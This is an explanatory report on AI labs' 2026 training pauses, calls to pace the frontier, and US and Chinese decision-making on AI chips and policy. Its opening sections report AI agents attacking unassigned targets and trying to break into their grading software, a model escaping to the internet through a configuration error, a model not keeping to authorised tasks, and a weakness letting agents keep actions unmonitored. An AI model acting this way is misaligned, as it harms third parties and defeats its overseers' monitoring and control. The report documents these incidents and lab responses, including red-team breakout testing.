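OpenAI's first pause followed an accident. In July 2026, a swarm of its AI agents being tested on their hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets nobody had assigned them and tried to break into the software that graded them. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

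| Decision | Trigger | Length | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training meant for products, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | Anthropic paused some training after incidents of its own |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 during the pause |
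| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests the model did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks | Open-ended when reported | Google released four Gemini 4 models by 18 November |
| Anthropic delays training of its next model | A decision to require better security and alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January | OpenAI widened access to its Astra models on 2 December |

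For a few weeks in August the industry seemed to slow. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when nobody may overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement. On 31 August Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks. It had its own reasons, since its models had been involved in similar but less serious incidents. The two labs that stopped within weeks of each other may therefore have been responding to the same danger rather than to each other.

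OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, on 3 September. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) put the suspension at 11 days. During that time OpenAI barred its training systems from the internet and had teams of agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed.

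OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival relying on public statements would have believed for three weeks that OpenAI was still paused. The day before the announcement, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

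Anthropic postponed pretraining in November, though no accident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei wrote that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 others were moving. Smaller research projects continued, which reduced what the company lost by waiting. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

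OpenAI and Anthropic each announced their pauses in the company's name, so it is unclear what part individual directors played. Under OpenAI's framework, the decisions were Altman's unless the directors' committee overruled him. None of the four appears to have needed an order from a regulator.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

Employees called for a slower industry before chief executives did. In July 2026, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow the whole frontier.

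Amodei adopted the phrase and linked to the statement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the entire internet.

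He also said he had seen little value in the 2023 calls to pause because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 he thought another year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, labs in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first, the one a lab could take without slowing down much.

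*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span. Altman agreed and promised the same access for evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right" but proposed no policy, as Outlook India noted in *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder, also supported the proposal. Zuckerberg did not, and according to ETV Bharat, he implied three days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

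Amodei's essay clearly influenced when OpenAI made its promise on evaluators, but the wider change of view had other causes too. Altman said pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, and OpenAI had already paused once.

By the end of November, the leaders publicly agreed on more, but the race had not clearly slowed. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements, including audits, evaluators inside every lab and a limit on recursive self-improvement. A lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next. Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day wait for its own frontier models, with an exemption for safety work.

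Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman replied the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also acknowledged that their company's September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. An Axios column that appeared in Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026) pointed out that eleven weeks after the first essay there were still no new laws or real enforcement, although the labs had signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

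The labs also kept releasing products. Google released its four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Even the promise on evaluators had weakened in practice. Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access an employee has, partly to protect their intellectual property.

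### Investors, customers and employees

Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote its founders, but investors still influence the company because it may need more of their money. Mowshowitz put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash before the listing at $131 billion. With the $81.3 billion raised in the listing, the company had enough cash for only about a quarter of those commitments. The rest has to come from future revenue or new capital, and both depend on models that customers prefer to a rival's. In Richardson's terms, the commitments add to *g*, the drive that would remain even if rivals stood still.

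Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as a plan built on recursive self-improvement and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. In his second essay, Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement, dangerous for any company. The two positions are compatible if people stay involved at every stage. But investors have bought shares in a company that expects to profit from moving as far toward full recursive self-improvement as it safely can.

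Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the November delay was announced, Tech Trenches noted, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. The delay was not news to careful readers, because the prospectus filed on 26 October had mentioned a postponement of more than a month as a risk to the business.

Customers mostly reward speed, as both code reds suggest, but they can also give a lab reasons for caution. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and a company may look for another supplier if its current supplier's agents have entered its systems. SpaceX is both a customer and a rival of OpenAI. In August OpenAI moved to cut off a coding tool owned by SpaceX because it doubted SpaceX would respect its terms of use. In December it reversed the decision and extended access to its Astra models, saying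 the new agreement had stronger protections. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, so it is unclear how much the money mattered.

Employees have used their influence in both directions. In 2023 OpenAI's staff restored Sam Altman as chief executive after the board removed him, and many had a financial interest in doing so. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, is listed as a supporter of the 2026 statement. The statement asked governments to act but did not ask the signatories' own employers to stop, so signing it carried less risk than refusing to work on a model. By late November, according to the Axios column, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

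Employees can also influence companies quietly when they choose where to work. Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose it. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would mislead its rivals about what attracts staff. A larger problem, which Amodei concedes, is that the method works best for a leading company, and taking the lead also speeds up everyone else.

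### Are the leaders trapped?

OpenAI stopped training twice and Anthropic delayed its next model, both without waiting for a rival to agree. These pauses show that competition does not always prevent a lab from slowing down alone, although the employees' statement and Anthropic's February policy are both based on the assumption that it does.

Those halts were short compared with the gaps between competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a lab leads by three months and its rivals keep their speed, stopping all work for 11 days would use up about an eighth of its lead, and stopping for six weeks would use up about half. The lab loses less of its lead if other research continues, as it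 did at Anthropic.

OpenAI and Anthropic were also the companies with a lead they could give up by slowing down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto judged in September that the two dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. That fits Anthropic's February policy, under which a significant lead makes a pause possible. It doesn't show that a lab in third place would stop, and Google kept releasing models through the autumn.

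Accidents seem to have done more than appeals for restraint to make company leaders hold back. OpenAI paused training twice after failures of its own systems, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results. In each case, continuing could have harmed the company whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's six-week delay is the best evidence that leaders can hold back without a failure at their own company, though it came only four months after the Hugging Face attack, and Amodei had urged every lab to act as if that attack had happened to them.

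Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by serious negotiations with Beijing. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. If Lifland is right about the time needed, no chief executive can slow AI development for long enough alone.

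### Whether restraint serves the incumbents

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to control. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but businesses making many small, specialised models cannot. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that if rules applied only to frontier labs, the incumbents could write them and then shut out newcomers.

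These objections apply to different versions of the law. A law that covered only the most capable models would spare the small developers Sacks describes but still burden a new company trying to reach the frontier. Audits and resident evaluators cost much the same whether a lab has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so the criticism fits those proposals best. It fits the waiting period less well, because a lab gains most from using a new model in research when that model is ahead of everyone else's.

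Amodei's first essay gives the critics some support. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which means the leaders would stay ahead. But he also opposes using federal law to block stricter state laws, and he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with regulations. A company that mainly wanted legal protection would more likely seek the opposite.

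The companies' own pauses are harder to describe as capture, since they bound nobody else and rivals kept releasing models. Tech Trenches complains instead that outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's delay. They never saw the original November date, will not see training start, and have to take the company's word on when its security is good enough. The author still believes Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Evaluators with the access Amodei first promised could check the dates.

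## How Washington decides

By December 2026 the federal government had changed its rules on selling American chips to China many times, but Congress had passed no law on how fast or how carefully American labs may work. No federal law requires an AI lab to let in outside evaluators. The chip decisions are easier to study because officials have to publish them as rules, and some officials have argued about them in public.

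### Who can do what

In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress gave the president broad power to restrict exports on national security grounds. The Commerce Department exercises most of this power through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the rules and issues the licences. Other departments review licence applications and can appeal decisions, ultimately to the president.

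| Who | What they can do alone | What they cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| President | Order departments to write, suspend or withdraw rules; cancel executive orders; bargain with Beijing | Spend money or create new crimes without Congress |
| White House advisers | Influence which proposals reach the president, and when | Issue anything binding |
| Commerce Department | Issue export rules and licences; delay action against a company | Resist a direct order from the president |
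| Treasury Department | Impose financial sanctions; restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies | Change export rules |
| Defense Department | Choose which AI the armed forces buy; name companies it links to China's military | Stop exports to those companies |
| Congress | Question officials, subpoena records, refuse money | Pass a law without the president, unless two-thirds of each house agree |

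The president can overrule any department, but only on matters that reach him. A cabinet secretary can therefore delay a decision for months by not raising it with him.

Officials can also move much faster than legislators. In November 2026 BIS issued a 132-page rule on AI chips without first asking for comments, citing the 2018 act (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, had introduced a bill with a similar purpose in 2025. It had passed the House but not become law (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*).

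### From the first controls to the H20

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration began to require licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and officials normally refused them. White House national security staff were the main advocates of the policy. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had argued in a speech that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarises the stated aim as restricting China's ability to buy or make chips critical for military advantage.

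Washington would probably have imposed some further restrictions even without Sullivan. The first Trump administration had already restricted the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC, and both parties in Congress wanted to go further. But the earlier measures targeted specific companies, whereas the 2022 controls covered all of China, and the White House staff probably had more influence over that change.

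Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with weaker versions that fell just inside the limits. BIS tightened the limits in October 2023 to cover those chips. Nvidia then designed an even weaker chip, the H20, for Chinese customers.

DeepSeek's reasoning model brought Nvidia's H20 chip into dispute in January 2025. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House committee on China asked the new Trump administration to consider restricting the chip. In April, NPR reported that the White House had dropped a plan to do so after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club. Within a week, Nvidia disclosed that the government now required an export licence for the H20, citing the risk that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion.

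The government reversed the decision in July. Huang met Trump at the White House, and a few days later Nvidia announced that it would receive licences. The New York Times reported that Huang had won over several officials and had an ally in David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave a commercial reason on television, saying that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. Trump told reporters he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had negotiated a lower share.

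Huang pressed for H20 sales to China to resume and Trump made the decision, but it is less clear that Huang's lobbying drove it. In April China had restricted exports of the rare-earth magnets that American manufacturers need, and Lutnick linked the H20 to the talks over those magnets. Trump may have wanted something to trade even without Huang's lobbying.

### Opening the market to the H200

Trump's advisers stopped a larger sale that autumn. According to The Wall Street Journal, Huang wanted to sell China a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, and Trump considered raising it with Xi Jinping when they met in October. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Lutnick and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, advised against it, and Trump did not raise it.

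They succeeded only in part. On 8 December Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an older chip than Blackwell but with more than six times the processing performance of the H20, and that the government would take a 25 percent cut. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration collected the money through a tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States on their way to China.

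The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) put the decision into a rule in January. Until then, officials had presumed that they would deny a licence for such chips. They now judge each application on its merits if the chip falls below set limits on processing performance and memory speed. BIS said the change was necessary to maintain American "technological superiority" in AI.

The Biden administration had restricted chips for much the same purpose, and supporters believed that Chinese labs would fall behind without them. According to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Huang has argued that selling China more chips benefits the United States. Supporters of each policy say it protects the American lead, so that justification explains little about why an administration chose one over the other. The choice probably depended more on what the president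 wanted from Beijing at the time and whom he had last listened to.

The rule, as published in the Federal Register, lets a company send China and Macau at most half as many units of a chip, such as Nvidia's H200, as it ships to American customers. Exporters must also show that Chinese orders will not take factory capacity away from chips for American buyers, and the recipients must screen their own users.

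These conditions allowed Commerce to approve sales of more than 850,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Potentially Telling': Tim Scott Threatens to Subpoena Lutnick* reported that the Pentagon had linked some of the buyers to China's military. The Pentagon evidently could not keep the chips from those companies, even though it had identified them.

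Late in 2025, Congress considered setting its own limits on chip sales to China. The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to make chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. Nvidia lobbied against it. Anthropic and Microsoft supported it, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon did too. All three buy large numbers of chips and would have gained from being served first. Congressional leaders left the measure out of the final defence bill.

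### The November 2026 rule

The latest turn began with a dispute over Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore that rents out computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. Its clients include Chinese companies. American authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. In June 2025, after the department had asked for its records, Nvidia put the company on its own "no sell" list, Tang reported.

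White House and intelligence officials had pressed Lutnick since autumn 2025 to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*, which drew on reporting by Axios. The list restricts a foreign company's access to American technology. Sources said Lutnick resisted because a listing could worsen trade tensions with China. His under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, reportedly told other officials, "That's a decision for the secretary." In May 2026 Rubio, who is also national security adviser, sent Lutnick a memo setting out concerns about the company.

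On 5 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly asked Lutnick in the White House Situation Room why Megaspeed was still not on the list. Commerce denies that the conversation took place. Eight days later Bessent said on television that Treasury, Defense, State and the trade representative had favoured a listing for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

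Under Commerce's regulations, a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury adds companies to the Entity List by majority vote. The departments that disagreed with Lutnick had enough votes, but Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the list. Lutnick could apparently delay for a year what most of the other departments wanted, without having to refuse it openly.

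His critics suspect that Nvidia had too much influence over him. The New York Times reported that he had resisted tighter limits on the company's sales to China. A person familiar with Commerce's investigation denied that Nvidia had intervened, according to the Financial Express article *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

Much of the evidence fits a wider policy of avoiding friction with Beijing. Milwaukee Sun's *US Senate Banking Committee seeks Lutnick, Jensen's testimony* (2026), citing CBS News, noted that Commerce had added no company to the Entity List since October 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) also suspended for a year a rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. If so, Lutnick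 put one of the president's aims ahead of another. Such a policy would also have suited Nvidia, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

On 16 November the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's national security staff, got their way by other means when BIS issued a new rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), said the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" those two bodies. Departments rarely tell the public that someone else wrote their rules, and lawyers at WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took the wording as a sign of how divided the government was.

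The rule deals with rented computing power. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia already needed an American licence to buy advanced chips, as BIS had reminded exporters in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), but it could rent access to chips owned by others. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

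Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence to receive advanced chips if they provide Chinese companies with computing power above a set threshold. The law firm Holland & Knight gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 H200s, in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some American and preapproved companies. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

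WilmerHale questions whether BIS had the power to do this. The bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported Lawler's bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law, but in November it acted without one.

The Megaspeed affair probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. In July the Chinese lab Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, a model that nearly matched its leading American rivals, and a White House official accused the company of using Nvidia chips remotely through Thailand. *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Commerce was already examining whether it could restrict remote access under existing law. A rule of this kind was therefore likely. Without the public row and Huang's brief resignation from Nvidia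 that month, Lutnick might have delayed it until after the summit.

Congress had no vote on the rule, but its committees increased the pressure. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, asked Lutnick to testify in December. Lutnick agreed and then withdrew. Scott called this "troubling and potentially telling", threatened to compel him, and ordered Nvidia, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro to preserve documents, according to *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). About an hour after the threat, the White House announced that Lutnick would appear. Pending Senate bills would give Congress a more direct role in these decisions, including a right to review licences for advanced chips.

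### What the president decided about pace

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he insisted that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. He rejected Amodei's call for new guardrails and dismissed the warnings that AI might threaten humanity as "a hoax". The slogan presents coming second as ruinous, which worsens the security dilemma.

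Sixteen days later Trump nevertheless signed an agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. None of these measures limits how fast a lab may develop AI. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. A company might still hesitate to break it, because the president influences its export licences and government contracts.

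On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported. The appointment did not by itself impose any legal duty on the labs.

Binding federal rules mostly govern who may receive American technology. Someone who deliberately breaks the export rules can go to prison, but no federal law specifically prohibits a lab from training a dangerous model too quickly, although the lab may be held liable in court for the damage. States have gone further. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and California has sued OpenAI over its agents' hacking that summer.

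Speeding up the race takes fewer people in Washington than slowing it down. The Commerce Department can restrict a Chinese company with a rule that takes effect in days. A binding limit on how American labs train their models would almost certainly need a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature. Trump could act alone on smaller measures, such as using existing law to restore the safety reporting requirement he removed.

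### Whether companies use the China race to avoid regulation

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, argues that the industry has cited the race with China to resist regulation since the mid-2010s. Its examples include the campaigns against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. In each case, opponents warned that regulation would help China. The institute thinks companies now also use the argument to ask for subsidies, direct investment and controls on their competitors.

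In one of the institute's most telling examples, OpenAI told the government that letting AI developers train on copyrighted works was a matter of national security. Whether authors are paid has little obvious connection to Chinese military power, so the claim looks like an existing commercial aim with a security argument attached.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He quotes OpenAI warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Vice President J.D. Vance telling a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. According to Abiri, the belief suits both companies, which want freedom from oversight, and politicians, who want a simple story.

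Abiri argues that the policy makes sense only if a lead gained by moving faster will last, regulation slows companies down considerably, and the extra speed makes the country safer on balance. He disputes all three assumptions. Against the first, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a country that drops its safety rules gives up lasting protection for a temporary lead.

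His figures are a good reason to doubt that deregulation produces a lasting lead, unless self-improving AI makes even a short lead decisive. They do not show where the policy came from. Companies clearly benefit from the story of a race, but officials might believe it even without the companies' influence.

There is good evidence that many leaders in Washington sincerely fear China. The Biden administration imposed the 2022 chip controls nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared, when few voters or lobbyists were thinking about chatbots. The controls also hurt Nvidia, one of America's most successful technology companies, which had warned that it might lose $400 million in sales in a single quarter. Abiri himself cites research by Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon on "hawkish biases", the tendency of people in a conflict to favour confrontation. Leaders with these biases would fear China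 even without lobbying.

It is too strong to say that officials formed their views independently of the industry. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the national commission that advised Congress and the president on AI and China between 2018 and 2021, and its final report called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. AI Now points to people who have moved from the industry into government. David Sacks was a technology investor, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, came from the AI company Scale AI. These officials may be sincere, but they may also have formed their views among people who profit from those views, and internal memos would not show that influence.

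The race argument has also failed in Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said the country needed it to avoid losing to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Companies also want different things. AI Now notes that restrictions on chip exports closed off a huge market for Nvidia and angered Oracle, which sells data centre services. Anthropic has long asked for tighter restrictions, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Whether an administration tightens or loosens the chip rules, it will therefore please some companies, and that alone does not prove that they caused the decision.

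Nvidia's own record is mixed. It won permission to export the H20 again and later the H200, both times after Huang had spoken to Trump in person. It lost in October 2022, April 2025 and November 2026, and failed to get Blackwell approved between the last two. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu and colleagues, calls technology actors "power brokers" in its subtitle. The phrase fits Huang fairly well. He could bargain with the president over terms and timing, but he could not stop a rule once the president's security officials and members of Congress backed it.

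In the autumn of 2026, Trump refused to slow the AI race even after Amodei and Altman had called for a slowdown. This is the strongest evidence that the state does more than serve the labs. Trump still had corporate allies, since Meta's position was closer to his and Nvidia sells more chips when AI development speeds up. But if the labs had invented the race with China only to escape regulation, Washington should have become much less concerned about it once the two leading labs began asking to be regulated.

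## How Beijing decides, and what the two leaders have agreed

American officials argued about Megaspeed on television, but Chinese officials settle such disputes in private. Outsiders usually learn the result from a published plan or a short official summary, known as a readout. They can therefore be fairly sure who holds authority over AI in China, but much less sure who persuaded whom.

### Who makes AI policy in China

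Xi Jinping leads the Communist Party, the state and the armed forces. The party's Politburo ranks below him, and its Standing Committee has seven members. The Politburo held study sessions on AI in October 2018 and April 2025. At each, a scientist lectured and then Xi gave instructions. In 2025 he called for self-reliance in chips and basic software, and for AI that has practical uses. He also described the risks as unprecedented and asked for early-warning and emergency-response systems.

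In March 2023 the party created a Central Science and Technology Commission, which ranks above the ministries. State media have identified its head as Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and member of the Standing Committee, but the party has not published a full list of members.

The State Council, China's cabinet, turns the party's aims into national plans, and its ministries carry them out. Under rules in force since August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China must assess and register most chatbots before they open to the Chinese public. No American agency has a comparable veto over releases. But the Chinese regulator pays most attention to political content, and the rules do not cover research or services offered only abroad.

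Local governments provide much of the money. Some cities give start-ups vouchers for computing power. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that some provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. Xi does not always welcome this enthusiasm, and in July 2025 he asked officials whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

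The leading labs are private companies. DeepSeek's money came from a hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Moonshot AI is a start-up whose outside investors include Alibaba, a listed company with its own lab. There is no public evidence that a ministry told any of them which model to train.

Outsiders mostly have to infer how much Xi decides himself. In 2023 Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, traced the origins of China's AI regulations and found that scholars, companies and ministries had done much to shape them, within limits set by the leadership. At other times Xi seems to have intervened directly. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed officials, reported that Xi made the decision himself. The state can stop a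 private company at very short notice, but outsiders don't know whether Xi would use that power to stop an AI training run.

### Ideas from below and orders from above

In *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista compared how the two Cold War superpowers developed new weapons. In the United States, scientists and military officers usually proposed a weapon before anyone had established a need for it. They won over colleagues, promoted the idea more widely and waited for an outside event that made it look urgent. Political leaders endorsed the weapon only after that.

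In the Soviet Union, secrecy and central control stifled ideas from below. Researchers did some preparatory work, but large programmes began only when leaders ordered a response to a foreign advance. The state could then mobilise people and money very quickly.

Evangelista mainly studied tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons, but the pattern also fits larger bombs. Edward Teller had promoted the hydrogen bomb since the Second World War, and the Soviet atomic test of 1949 made it look urgent. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov warned Stalin in 1942 that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. A modest project followed, but Stalin ordered an all-out effort only in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. One exception is the intercontinental ballistic missile, which the Soviet Union successfully tested in 1957, before the United States did.

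China's record on AI fits neither half neatly. In July 2017 the State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Chinese Academy of Engineering had been developing its own proposal, called "AI 2.0", for more than a year before the plan appeared. Many accounts treat the plan as a reaction to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. The order of events is closer to Evangelista's American sequence, because Chinese scientists had an idea, a foreign success made it look urgent, and the leadership endorsed it.

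Beijing's response to American chip controls looks more Soviet. In May 2024 the government set up a third national chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips, and the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. The controls made the policy more urgent, but it predates them, as the first of these funds dates from 2014.

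Orders of this kind can also slow a lab down. According to the Financial Times, the authorities encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. The training failed and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips, which delayed the model.

DeepSeek's rise is the clearest departure from the Soviet pattern. Liang's hedge fund had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the 2022 controls. In 2024 he told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr that the company was aiming for AGI and that its problem was access to chips rather than money. China's leaders turned their attention to DeepSeek after it had built strong models. Liang met Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released its reasoning model, and attended a meeting between Xi and business leaders four weeks later.

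Escalation on the Chinese side can therefore start in more than one place. In Richardson's terms, part of China's reaction to its rival, *l*, comes from founders who want to match OpenAI. They would keep going even if Xi lost interest in the race, until someone ordered them to stop.

### Superintelligence or everyday use

Whether China's leaders are trying to reach AGI or superintelligence first is disputed.

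Those who think so often begin with a Politburo readout from April 2023, which called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. A month earlier, Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, had proposed that China give the field the same priority as its early nuclear weapons and satellite programmes. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University argue that state-backed researchers are also pursuing AGI by routes other than chatbots, such as systems that learn by acting in the physical world. If they are right, comparing Chinese and American chatbots would miss part of China's effort.

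Some company leaders are more explicit than the state about their AI goals. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

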